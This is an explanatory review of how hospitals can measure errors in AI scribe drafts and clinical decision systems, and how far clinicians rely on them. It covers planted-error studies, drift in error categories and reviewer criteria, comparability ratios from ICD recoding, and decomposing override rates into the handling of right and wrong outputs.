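The evidence that clinicians make notes more tentative is also weaker than the counts suggest. The comparison covers only the 52,542 sentences that clinicians rewrote, not the 216,199 they deleted or the 165,939 they added. The added sentences contained 77,981 hedging terms, but without a count for the deleted sentences, there is no way to tell whether the notes as a whole became less certain. The list of hedging terms is also broad enough to include "or" and "if", and changing "or" to "if" was the second most frequent swap.

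Edits can also make a note worse. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched for words that can present a patient as difficult or untruthful. These words appeared in 21.4% of 66,297 draft sections and in 24.0% of the signed versions. Clinicians introduced at least one in 5,453 sections and removed at least one from 3,307. The additions included "poor historian", "unreliable" and "refused".

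Many of the matches are probably harmless. The most frequent term in the drafts was "control", which made up about a third of all matches, and doctors routinely write about control of blood pressure or diabetes. The most frequently added term was "states", as in "the patient states". The direction of the change is believable because a few added terms, such as "poor historian", are hard to interpret charitably, but the percentages overstate how often notes contain stigmatising language.

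The three analyses draw on the same pilot, so they do not independently confirm one another. They also provide little information about drafts that clinicians rejected outright. For the stigma analysis, the researchers began with 98,331 pairs and excluded 32,034, about a third, because the clinician's version was empty. Some of these may be gaps in the data, but others may be drafts that the clinician discarded entirely, which would be the clearest overrides in the collection.

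### The UC Davis pilot

The University of California, Davis asked physicians which parts of AI-drafted notes were wrong, a question that none of the Irvine analyses included. In the Davis pilot, 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) reports the errors they found and how much they edited.

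The physicians evaluated 356 drafts of notes from their own visits, usually on the same day. They looked for four kinds of error and rated the harm each error could cause if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible risk to the patient, the physician or the health system) to 5 (potentially serious and imminent harm).

| Error | What it means | Drafts affected | Drafts in which it was rated 4 or 5 |
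| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | The draft lacks something the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | The draft contains false information that nobody discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | The draft misreports or misattributes something from the visit | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | The draft could lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

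Physicians rated 119 of the 142 errors between 1 and 3. The other 23 occurred in 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%). One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, and another gave an improper drug dose in the plan. Physicians rated both errors 4, so the doubled amiodarone dose might well get a 4 too. Hallucinations were less common than omissions but about twice as likely to be serious (22% against 11%).

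The tally probably excludes some trivial errors, because the results combine level 0 with "no concerns", and the examples for level 0 include advice on substance abuse that the clinician never gave. The 242 drafts (68%) with a perfect quality score may therefore include a few with mistakes that the physician considered harmless.

Like other weighted scores, that quality score can rate a draft with one severe error above a draft with several milder ones. It starts with one point for each of four kinds of error and subtracts 0.2 for each level of severity, so a perfect draft scores 4. A draft with a single level 5 error scores 3.0, while a draft with three different kinds of error at level 2 scores 2.8. Taylor and her colleagues report that only 11 drafts scored below 3, but that count excludes any draft whose only fault was one potentially dangerous error.

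The company that supplied the scribe measured editing by dividing word-level changes by the length of the final note, and could provide figures for 960 individual notes. The median share of words changed was 9.0%, and half of the notes fell between 2.5% and 21.9%. Physicians left 143 of the 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Draft quality alone can't easily explain such a wide range, since the physicians used the same product but differ in specialty and habits. At Irvine, too, 28 of 207 clinicians cut far more terms than the rest, while four left the number of everyday terms unchanged in every section. Specialty did not account for the pattern. A physician who changes 60% of a note may distrust the scribe or may be particular about prose.

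### Whether physicians corrected the errors

The pilot data don't show what share of serious errors physicians corrected before signing, which would be the most useful figure. The error ratings cover 356 drafts and the editing figures cover 960 notes, and the team has not matched the two, though it says that work is in progress. Physicians may have corrected all 19 drafts with serious errors, or some of the errors may still be in patients' records.

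Physicians edited about 85% of notes in one set and found an error above level 0 in only 32% of drafts in the other. If the two sets are similar, this rough comparison suggests that physicians edited more than half of all notes even though they would have reported no error in the draft. Most edited notes would then contain no corrections.

The results for ear, nose and throat surgeons also suggest that heavy editing does not necessarily mean a draft was bad. Their 26 evaluated drafts all received perfect scores, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data. Internal medicine physicians changed 9.5%, and some of their drafts scored as low as 1.4. Three surgeons are too few to support a general rule, but a hospital that used the share of words changed to find bad drafts would have checked the surgeons' drafts first, even though the surgeons reported no errors.

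In principle, matching errors to edits only requires checking whether each error a reviewer finds in a draft survives in the signed note. But when the reviewer is also the doctor who signs, an error she overlooks will appear in neither the list of errors nor the record of edits. The survey took a median of 38 seconds to complete, which made it practical but did little to encourage a search for errors. Taylor and her colleagues suggest that several reviewers compare future drafts with transcripts of the visits.

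They also recommend watching for changes in the share of notes that physicians edit heavily or not at all, as a sign of declining vigilance. The share of unedited notes would rise if physicians stopped checking them or if the software improved. A hospital would need to review some of the unedited notes against recordings to know which had happened.

Two months before the UC Davis paper appeared, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) asked in their editorial *AI Scribes* whether research on scribes measures what matters. They accepted that scribes save time and often produce reasonable notes, but argued that safety was still an urgent open question. They wanted researchers to classify errors and harms systematically, and to compare clinical outcomes between scribes and other ways of writing notes.

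The UC Davis team measured errors and potential harm, which answers part of this criticism. But doctors also make mistakes in notes they write themselves, and the study had no comparison group of notes written without AI, so the 5.3% doesn't show whether the scribe made documentation more or less dangerous.

In their editorial, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro also ask what happens to doctors' reasoning when software writes the first draft, since doctors work out what they think while writing. They cite a trial of AI-drafted pre-anaesthesia assessments in which experts judged that about one in six drafts would have a negative effect on clinical decisions. If a doctor never thinks of a diagnosis because the draft seemed complete, she makes no edit, and an analyst comparing the draft with the final note will count her as satisfied.

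In *AI Scribe Safety*, a letter responding to the editorial, Sorin and Klang (2026) argue that researchers should keep tracking errors after a clinician signs the note. Other clinicians copy notes, summarise them and use them to write referrals, so a wrong dose left uncorrected can reappear in the next medication list. Sorin and Klang also observe that review is poor at catching omissions, because nothing on the page shows what is missing.

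### Where an error enters

Knowing where an error came from would help a hospital fix it. *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* (Hose, Handley and colleagues, *BMJ Quality and Safety*) sorts errors first by stage, input or output, and then by type. For example, an AI scribe's microphone might fail to pick up the word "no" before "chest pain", which would be an input error. If the software received the word but left it out of the note, that would be an output error.

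The doctor's edit looks the same in both cases. To tell which stage introduced an error, the analyst needs the recording or transcript as well as the draft and the edited version. A study by Anderson and colleagues, cited in Zhou and colleagues' work on stigmatising language, had this material. Its transcripts contained an average of 13.9 errors per note, and 19.5% of these carried over into the note, or about 2.7 per note. By this count, the drafting step removed most transcription errors, and a clinician who saw only the draft could not tell how many there had been.

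Hose and colleagues tried their system on two applications. In a chatbot's answers to 27 medical questions from patients, they found 45 errors, 42% of them omissions, and judged a quarter to be of high clinical significance. In an AI scribe's notes on 11 simulated visits, they found 66 errors, 83% of them omissions, and judged none to be of high significance. These trials show that reviewers can sort errors in the output, but they provide no comparable evidence about the input half of the system.

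The UC Davis figures may undercount errors. Hose and colleagues found six errors per visit in their scribe study, whereas the UC Davis physicians reported 0.4 per draft. The scribes and the visits differed, and the UC Davis survey could count each kind of error only once per draft. Even so, the gap suggests that researchers who search for errors find many that a busy physician doesn't notice or doesn't consider worth reporting. If so, physicians fill in only a fraction of the drafts' omissions before signing the notes.

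### Drafts with planted errors

Giving clinicians drafts with known errors is a direct test of whether they check them. Biro and colleagues did this in a 2025 simulation with 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, each physician reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and could edit them before sending. Four of the drafts contained significant errors.

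One draft misspelt a drug name and another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination. The third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, which summarizes a study of 20 physicians for clinicians, reports that physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the flawed drafts on average. At least 13 physicians missed each error. Only five noticed the error in the draft about a sick child, and one physician corrected all four flawed drafts.

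Between 35% and 45% of physicians sent the flawed drafts without any edits, so a draft sent unedited has not necessarily been checked. For each error, at least 13 physicians missed it but at most nine sent the draft untouched, so at least four must have changed something else in the message and left the error in place. An analyst reading the log could easily take those edits as proof of careful review.

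This is one of the few studies to measure both trust and reliance in the same physicians. When asked afterwards, 18 of the 20 (90%) said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. By the definition used here, most of them had over-relied on the drafts. Because only two physicians did not express trust, the study cannot show whether more sceptical physicians catch more errors.

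All the physicians worked from drafts, so the study didn't measure how many would have missed the child's condition when writing a reply from scratch. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. Altschuler and colleagues had predicted that clinicians would find it hard to resist draft notes that already look complete.

Doctors could catch more or fewer errors in ordinary practice than in the simulation. Real patients give them more reason to read carefully, and the scoping review of portal messages found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. But more than a fifth of the simulated drafts contained a significant error. If serious errors are much rarer in daily work, a doctor may go weeks without finding one and have little reason to keep looking.

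## Whether fixed categories of correction stay valid when the system changes

A hospital that tracks clinicians' corrections by type can interpret a trend only if each category covers the same errors before and after a system update. Suppose reviewers at a clinic classify the errors that doctors correct in an AI scribe's drafts, and 25% of them are omissions. The supplier installs a new model, and over the next three months the share falls to 17.5%. The new drafts may leave out less, but the share could also have fallen without any change in the drafts if reviewers started filing missing doses under "medication error" instead of "omission".

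### How categories fail

The table shows four ways categories can stop working. The examples come from an invented hospital that starts with rule-based drug alerts, adds software that drafts notes, and later adds an AI system that recommends tests, treatments and discharge throughout a patient's stay.

| Failure | From alerts to drafted notes | From drafted notes to decisions in several steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
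| A new error has no category | A draft invents a diagnosis, which no drug alert could do | The system repeats advice that was right on Monday but wrong by Wednesday |
| A category empties | "Duplicate-drug warning" has no use, because drafts contain no warnings | "Wording" nearly disappears, because the system writes little prose |
| A category's meaning shifts | "Omission" used to mean a missing warning and now means a missing fact | "Omission" now means a test or treatment that the system did not recommend in time |
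| The mix of cases changes | Alerts appeared only when doctors ordered drugs, but drafts cover every visit | The hospital uses the new system for inpatients, who are sicker than clinic patients |

Reviewers have to assign an error to a category even if none fits. Some will choose "other", and some will choose the nearest category, which makes an old problem look more common and leaves the new one uncounted. For example, they might file an invented diagnosis under "wrong patient data", a category meant for alerts based on an old weight or allergy list. The hospital would then look for a fault in its database and find none.

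Corrections in a category can stop because the supplier fixed the problem or because the error has become impossible. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited AI systems that make a series of decisions about the same patient. When they gave the systems the complete record and asked for a decision at an earlier point in the stay, 51.2% of the decisions before the final one explicitly relied on results that did not exist yet. When they released the evidence step by step, this error could not occur, because the systems did not yet have the later results. A hospital that changed its software's inputs in this way would see the error disappear even though the model was the same.

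When a system makes repeated decisions, what counts as an omission depends on timing. Chen and colleagues counted a missing test or treatment as unacceptable only if the patient needed it within the current decision window or the system explicitly declined it. Without such a rule, a reviewer could count one missing test as five omissions because the system left it out on five successive days.

Cause-of-death statistics have the same problem, which is better documented there. In 1999 the United States moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). According to the National Safety Council's *Technical Appendix Introduction*, the old category of "accidents" had included complications of medical care and adverse effects of drugs, which accounted for 3,504 deaths in 1998. The new category left them out, so the "accidents" totals for 1998 and 1999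 cover different sets of causes.

A change in the mix of cases can change the figures even when the categories and the software stay the same. Chen and colleagues ran three AI systems on cases from a Chinese hospital, an American hospital and a set of teaching vignettes. Among cases that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, the share with at least one potentially unsafe decision was 63.6% for the Chinese hospital, 76.2% for the American hospital and 39.6% for the vignettes. Some of this difference probably comes from the number of decisions per case, which averaged 4.8, 5.8 and 2.7 respectively, since a longer case gives a system more chances to make a mistake. A hospital that extends its software from short visits to long admissions should therefore report errors per decision, and separately for each type of case.

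### Fixed and revisable categories

The main argument for fixed categories is that they allow comparison. The AHRQ taxonomy of override reasons by Boxwala and colleagues is meant for comparing institutions, but the same argument applies to comparing different years at one institution. A hospital that rewrites its categories after every update may describe its current software well, but it will struggle to show whether the software is getting better.

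The argument for revising a fixed list of categories is that it covers only the errors its writers foresaw. Boxwala and colleagues say their taxonomy is "not meant to be static" and expect its domains to change as decision support is put to new uses. Keeping categories fixed and revising them are compatible if revisions are infrequent and someone measures their effect.

The ICD has worked roughly like this since 1900, with a revision about every ten years. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001) acknowledge in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* that new revisions are expensive and can badly disrupt trends, but consider them essential for keeping up with medicine. The United States used the ninth revision for 20 years. A hospital can't wait that long to revise its categories if its supplier changes the model every few months.

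Splitting a category does little damage, because an analyst can recover the old total by adding up the new categories. ICD-10, for example, replaced a single code for acute heart attack with six codes for different sites in the heart. Merging categories loses detail permanently, and moving the boundary between two categories breaks both trends. A hospital could therefore keep a short list of broad categories and split them when it needs more detail, for example by dividing "omission" into omitted doses, test results and follow-up plans. This seems the best compromise for most hospitals, although it fails when the software makes an error that fits none of the broad categories.

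### Criteria drift

Reviewers may start to apply the written definitions differently even if the definitions stay the same. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* They built a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for text from language models, and watched nine practitioners use it. A model extracted names from tweets, and the practitioners marked each result good or bad.

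Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them at first failed any output in which an extracted item was not a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. In a chart of errors over time, this change would look like an improvement in the model.

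Similarly, a clinic reviewer who has read hundreds of drafts that leave out the patient's occupation may stop thinking of it as an omission. Shankar and colleagues argue that more practice would not settle raters' criteria, because people develop them in response to the particular outputs they see. They conclude that raters may need to grade again whenever the outputs change. The argument is plausible, but a short session with nine software practitioners is weak evidence about clinical reviewers who work from a written manual for a year.

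*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) similarly reports that participants became more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability after seeing a model's outputs. The paper discusses whether their standards had changed or they were only reacting to the outputs in front of them. A hospital could test this by having its reviewers recode some old drafts. If their standards have changed, the new codes should differ from the original ones.

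*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) reports a test of this kind with 63 researchers at Duke University. Each researcher rated seven research ideas and, a median of 23 days later, a second set of seven. One idea was in both sets, which the researchers had not been told to expect. The reliability of the repeated ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score twice.

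The average score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that individuals were inconsistent, a weaker finding than the drift in its title. This difference matters for a hospital's records because reviewers who become more lenient together create a false trend, whereas inconsistent reviewers make a trend harder to see.

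Zhang and colleagues also show why it matters to correct for such changes. Between the rounds, they tuned an AI system to the first set of ratings. The system's later ideas seemed better, but this gain disappeared once they corrected for the change in ratings of the repeated idea. Noise may partly explain why it disappeared, since the correction depends on a single idea per person, but without that idea they would have had no way to question the gain.

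### An audit of decisions made in several steps

Chen and colleagues give a good indication of what correction records will need to cover as AI systems take on longer tasks. They replayed 300 past cases with up to seven AI systems. At each step, a system received only the evidence available by then and recommended tests, treatment and whether to discharge the patient. Three raters with clinical backgrounds scored every decision in a sample of the cases, and senior physicians settled the larger disagreements.

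The raters scored each decision for validity, from 0 (clinically unacceptable) to 2 (acceptable), and for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). A decision can score well on one scale and poorly on the other. For example, an unnecessary blood test may be unjustifiable but harmless, and a reasonable treatment may carry a real risk.

Among the Chinese hospital's cases with an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2% included a decision with moderate or severe potential harm, and 24.8% included an unacceptable decision. At least 30% therefore included a potentially harmful decision but none that the raters called unacceptable. Reviewers who recorded only whether each decision was acceptable would have missed the potential harm in those cases.

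Chen and colleagues then tested what happens after a correction. They stopped each case at the system's first apparent error, gave the system different kinds of feedback, and ran the next two steps. The table gives the results for 150 sampled errors.

| Feedback after the error | Original error gone at the next step | Error gone and next decision sound | New potentially unsafe problem within two steps |
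| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.0% | Not given | 16.0% |
| "Reject and reconsider" | 24.8% | 15.0% | 19.7% |
| The problem, the right action and the reason | 73.6% | 56.0% | 30.2% |

A bare rejection removed the original error about as often as no feedback at all. Explaining the error removed it far more often, but new problems were 10.5 percentage points more common after a detailed correction than after a bare rejection. The size of that difference is quite uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1).

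Chen and colleagues suggest that a system may keep following a correction after the patient's situation has changed. In an invented example, a system recommends continuing warfarin before an operation, and a doctor tells it to stop the drug because of the bleeding risk. Two days after the operation, the patient could safely restart warfarin, but the system still recommends withholding it, which leaves the patient at risk of a stroke.

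The evidence for this explanation is limited. Claims unsupported by the latest evidence made up 21% of the new problems after a detailed correction and 13% after a bare rejection. Most of the new problems were of other kinds, such as a missing test or an unsuitable drug.

An accept-or-override record cannot capture this kind of harm. In the warfarin example, the log would show that the doctor overrode the first recommendation, and an analyst would probably count that as a successful correction. The later advice would appear as a separate output, unconnected to the doctor's instruction. To find such cases, a hospital would have to link each correction to the system's next few outputs and have a reviewer record whether the original error was gone, whether the next decision was sound, and whether a new problem had appeared.

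These results come from replayed cases, so no patient received the recommended care. A language model wrote the corrections, and the raters considered only 72% of them clinically valid. The physician-based review confirmed 84 of the 150 original errors, although the pattern was similar when Chen and colleagues analyzed only those 84. A treating doctor's corrections might lead to fewer new problems, or to more if the doctor was in a hurry.

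The raters also disagreed a lot. When ten of them assessed the same 50 suspected errors, their kappa was 0.28 for whether there was an error, 0.16 for whether it could cause moderate or severe harm, and 0.04 for whether the decision was unacceptable. Combining several raters' scores and sending disputes to a senior physician helps, but a hospital with a single reviewer could not rely on a trend in these categories.

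Chen and colleagues used the same failure labels across seven AI systems, but they did not follow any system from one version to the next. Boxwala and colleagues and the studies of criteria drift did not do so either. None of this work tests whether a taxonomy of clinicians' corrections stays valid when a model is replaced, so a hospital that wants to use such a taxonomy should run its own checks.

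### Checks after an update

The hospital first needs to know which records belong to which version. A usable override record already includes the version of the output. A coded correction also needs the version of the category list and a record of which person or model assigned the category. For AI-drafted text, the software version should include the instructions given to the model, because a supplier can change these without changing the model. Chen and colleagues gave their clinical grading criteria a version number. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for language models that grade other models' work, includes a question about whether the criteria changed after developers had tuned the grader.

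Suppliers sometimes change a model without telling their customers, so a hospital should require notice of updates in its contract. It should also keep the date on every record so that it can later work out which version of the model was in use.

With these version stamps, an analyst can calculate the share of corrections coded "other" for each version. If the share rises from 4% to 11% after an update, someone should read those records. If half of them concern invented test results, the list probably needs a new category. A steady share is less informative, because reviewers may be forcing new errors into old categories. Reading a random sample from each existing category would help to find these misclassified errors.

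Two reviewers can also independently code the same sample of corrections from each software version, so that the analyst can compare kappa between versions. If kappa for "omission" falls from 0.75 to 0.45, the definition may no longer fit the errors the new software makes. The analyst should also check raw agreement, since kappa can fall merely because a category has become rare. This check can't detect a change that both reviewers make, such as no longer counting a missing occupation as an omission, because they will still agree with each other.

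To detect a change that its reviewers share, the hospital can keep a fixed set of coded corrections and have the reviewers code it again after each update. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes this method for language models that monitor other AI products. People label a set of items once, and the monitoring model scores them at regular intervals. The items and their labels never change, so a shift in the scores must come from the monitoring model.

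When Li replaced a judge with a newer version, the method correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs. It was right in 110 of 120 runs when Li instead gave the judge stricter instructions. Li also tried a common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test each time a new result arrives, which raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. A hospital that checks its figures every week can make the same mistake, so it should either use a method designed for repeated checks or decide beforehand when to test.

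Li's paper is a single-author preprint about automated judges. Clinicians may remember records they have seen before, so the hospital should mix the old records with new ones and leave them unmarked. The set should also be fairly large, given how inconsistent the Duke researchers were about a single item. The old records contain only old kinds of error, so the hospital should add records from each new version but keep analysing the original set separately.

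A language model used to recode thousands of hospital records may not follow a change in the definitions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 health conversations with answers from two models and reversed the meaning of the grading criteria while leaving the answers unchanged. The automated judge should have reversed every verdict, but it did so for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of the other's. If a hospital narrows its definition of "omission", a model might therefore keep coding much as before, and staff could wrongly conclude that the revision had no effect.

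Replacing the automated judge can also create a false trend. Chen and colleagues had a second judge grade some of the same hospital cases. Among the cases with an acceptable final diagnosis, the main judge found a potentially unsafe decision in 98.0% and the second, GPT-6.1 Sol, in 74.5%. A hospital that switched from the first judge to the second would record a fall of more than 20 percentage points even if the AI system it was monitoring had not changed.

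### Double coding and the comparability ratio

When a hospital does revise its categories, it needs a way to connect the old figures with the new ones. Health statisticians do this by coding the same records under both schemes. For the change to ICD-10, Anderson and colleagues used about 1.85 million American deaths from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and coded them again under ICD-10. They then calculated a *comparability ratio* for each cause of death:

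comparability ratio = records in the category under the new scheme / records in the category under the old scheme

Viral hepatitis accounted for 1,346 of these deaths under the old codes and 1,123 under the new ones, a ratio of 0.83. The number attributed to septicaemia, or blood poisoning, rose from 17,791 to 21,258, a ratio of 1.19. Both counts covered the same deaths, so the differences came entirely from the classification and its rules.

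The clinic can do the same with its scribe corrections. Suppose the reviewers code 200 corrections made before the update under both the old and the revised lists. They find 50 omissions under the old list and 35 under the revised one, a ratio of 35 / 50 = 0.70. The share of omissions falls from 25% to 17.5%, which is the entire fall the clinic observed after the update, so these figures are no evidence that the new drafts leave out less.

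A ratio this far from 1 is realistic, since the State of Michigan lists 0.70 for pneumonia and influenza. Anderson and colleagues explain that ICD-10 treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more illnesses than ICD-9 did, so a death certificate that mentions pneumonia and another disease is more likely to count towards the other disease. An analyst who didn't know this would have seen pneumonia deaths fall sharply in a single year and might have credited better treatment.

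The clinic can use the ratio to adjust its old figures. CDC, the US public health agency, advises multiplying the 1998 death rate by the ratio before comparing it with the 1999 rate. If omissions made up 20% of the clinic's corrections after the update, that would look like an improvement on the original 25% but a deterioration from the adjusted figure of 17.5%. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Caution on Assessing Trends in Causes of Death* warns that a coding change can hide real changes as well as create misleading ones.

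The ratio gives only the net effect, so the clinic should also publish how many records left the category and how many joined it. In this invented example, 20 left and five joined.

| | Omission, new list | Another category, new list | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omission, old list | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Another category, old list | 5 | 145 | 150 |
| Total | 35 | 165 | 200 |

If 20 records had left the category and 20 had joined, the ratio would have been 1.00, even though two fifths of the old omissions were now in other categories. The category would have looked stable but covered a different set of errors. Anderson and colleagues make the same point about causes of death.

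The ratio is also imprecise with 200 records. For the movements in the table, its approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.55 to 0.89, so the adjusted share of omissions could be from about 14% to 22%. The apparent deterioration to 20% falls within that range, and the clinic would need to double-code more records before acting on it.

Some corrections may change category because reviewers code inconsistently, not because the list changed. Much of the American recoding used software that applied the rules consistently, but a clinician may classify the same correction differently on two occasions. To estimate how often this happens, the clinic can ask its reviewers to recode part of the sample under the old list without seeing their earlier answers. If eight of the 50 omissions change category under the old list, the clinic shouldn't attribute all 20 departures to the revision.

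A ratio from one group of records may not suit another. CDC cautions against applying the national ratios to particular age groups, races or sexes, because causes of death differ between groups. Likewise, a primary care clinic and a surgical ward would need separate ratios if most of the clinic's omissions were missing doses, which the new list puts in another category, and most of the ward's were missing follow-up plans, which still count as omissions.

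A software update can change the errors in the drafts on the same day that reviewers start using a new list, whereas adopting ICD-10 didn't change what people died of. A ratio based only on old drafts may then be wrong for the new ones. The simplest solution is to revise the list at least a month before or after the update. If both have to happen together, the hospital should double-code a sample from each software version so that it can compare the versions under either list without using a ratio.

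## What an override rate can show about reliance

Describing appropriate reliance takes at least two numbers, one for how clinicians respond to correct outputs and one for how they respond to wrong ones. An override rate mixes the two into a single number, which also depends on how often the software is wrong, and that has nothing to do with the clinicians. Logging every response and coding every reason consistently would not fix these problems.

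### Three quantities behind one rate

Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of wrong outputs that clinicians override, and f the share of right outputs that they override. (The letters h and f stand for hits and false alarms.) Out of N outputs, e × N are wrong, and clinicians override a share h of those. The remaining (1 − e) × N are right, and clinicians override a share f of those. Adding the two groups of overrides and dividing by N gives

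override rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

A clinician who relies on the software appropriately has a high h and a low f. Over-reliance is 1 − h, the share of wrong outputs she follows, and under-reliance is f. The formula holds by definition, but applying it requires someone to class every output as right or wrong, which is hard in cases like the warfarin order, where both the alert and the override were sound.

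Take two invented clinics that each receive 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs overridden, out of 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Right outputs overridden, out of 900 | 10 | 90 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| h | 90% | 10% |
| f | 1.1% | 10% |
| Outputs handled correctly | 980 | 820 |

Clinic A catches nearly every error and rarely rejects good advice. Clinic B overrides a tenth of the wrong outputs and a tenth of the right ones, the same pattern we would see if its clinicians rejected every tenth output without reading it. Clinic B would have done better by accepting every output, which would have given 900 correct results.

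With a 10% override rate and 10% of outputs wrong, h could be anything from 0 to 100%. More extreme override rates narrow that range. If clinicians override only 2% of outputs and 10% are wrong, then for every 1,000 outputs they override 20 and must follow at least 80 of the 100 wrong outputs. A hospital can therefore detect severe over-reliance from the override rate and a separate estimate of the error rate e, even if nobody has checked how clinicians responded to particular errors.

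### When the software improves

Suppose clinicians override 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, and a new version of the software cuts the share of wrong outputs from 20% to 5%.

Before: 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 20%

After: 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75%

The override rate falls by more than half, although the clinicians respond to correct and incorrect outputs as they did before. A supplier could present this fall as growing trust.

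The same fall could also mean that clinicians were checking less. If the new version is no better and 20% of its outputs are still wrong, the override rate drops to 8.75% when clinicians override about 24% of wrong outputs (h) instead of 80%, and still override 5% of correct ones (f). They would then be following about three quarters of the errors. The hospital therefore can't tell from the override rate alone whether the update made patients safer or less safe.

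An override rate can stay the same while reliance improves. If 20% of outputs are wrong, and clinicians override 40% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones, their override rate is 16%. If training leads them to override 60% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones, the rate is still 16%.

### Finding the errors that nobody overrode

Estimating h and f requires knowing the correct answer for each output, or for a sample of outputs. Chart review can provide these answers, though reviewers can disagree and hindsight can bias their judgments. The sample must include outputs that clinicians accepted, because any errors they missed are among those outputs.

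Reviewing only the overrides would show that 90 of 100 were justified at clinic A and ten of 100 at clinic B. It would not separate clinic A from a third clinic that had 400 wrong outputs per 1,000 and the same 90 justified and ten unjustified overrides. Clinicians at the third clinic overrode only 22.5% of the wrong outputs (h), and the other 310 went through.

Missed errors are hard to count when they are rare. Clinic A's 900 accepted outputs contain ten errors, so a random sample of 100 would contain about one. If reviewers found one, they would estimate nine missed errors in all and an h of 91%. If they found none, they would estimate an h of 100%, and if they found three, 77%. A sample of 100 is large enough to distinguish clinic A from clinic B, where reviewers would find about ten errors, but too small to track a modest change from one quarter to the next.

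Test cases with known answers make chart review unnecessary. *Do as AI say*, a study of physicians who received diagnostic advice, suggests introducing clinicians to a system with a library of curated cases that show its strengths and weaknesses. A hospital that recorded clinicians' responses to such cases could calculate h and f directly, although clinicians may read more carefully when they know a case is a test.

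### Whether the output changed the decision

Correctness labels don't show whether a clinician followed the software or merely agreed with it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice, and then let them revise it. They leave out cases in which the first answer already matched the advice, because nobody can tell from those whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. They then calculate two shares:

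relative AI reliance = cases where she switched from a wrong answer to right advice / cases where she was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = cases where she kept a right answer against wrong advice / cases where she was right and the advice was wrong

In an invented example, a doctor decides 1,000 cases that each have two possible answers, such as whether to start a drug. She records her own answer, sees the software's, and then makes her final decision.

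| | Software wrong | Software right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All cases | 100 | 900 |
| Her first answer matched the software's | 40 | 800 |
| Her first answer differed, and she kept it | 54 | 30 |
| Her first answer differed, and she switched | 6 | 70 |

Her relative self-reliance is 54 / 60, or 90%, and her relative AI reliance is 70 / 100, or 70%. Her h is only 54%, because she followed 46 of the 100 wrong outputs. She gave up a right answer in six of those 46 cases. In the other 40 she had already made the same mistake, so she probably needs to learn more about the drug. Seeing her mistake confirmed may also have kept her from reconsidering it, an effect that relative self-reliance leaves out. An analyst with only correctness labels couldn't tell the six cases from the 40, and might conclude that she defers to the software too easily.

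Both shares are unstable for people who seldom disagree with the software. If a doctor's first answer always matches the advice, she has no cases in either denominator, so neither share can be calculated for her.

For answers that are numbers, researchers on advice-taking use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. If a doctor plans to give 5 mg of warfarin, the software suggests 3 mg and she orders 4 mg, the weight is (4 − 5) / (3 − 5) = 0.5. An override log would count this as a rejection, although she moved halfway to the suggested dose. The weight measures how much the advice influenced her, not whether following it was appropriate, because it doesn't depend on which dose was right.

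### Separating too little reliance from poor choices

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to calling every accepted error over-reliance, and they separate how often a person follows an AI from how well that person chooses when to follow it. This distinction resolves a contradiction found in many experiments. People working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little, but most of the lost performance comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests too much reliance.

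They define the *reliance level* as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. The doctor in the example switched to the software's answer in 76 of her 160 disagreements with it, so her reliance level was 47.5%. The software was right in 100 of those disagreements, so the best level was 62.5%. By this definition she under-relies on the software overall, even though she switched to a wrong answer six times.

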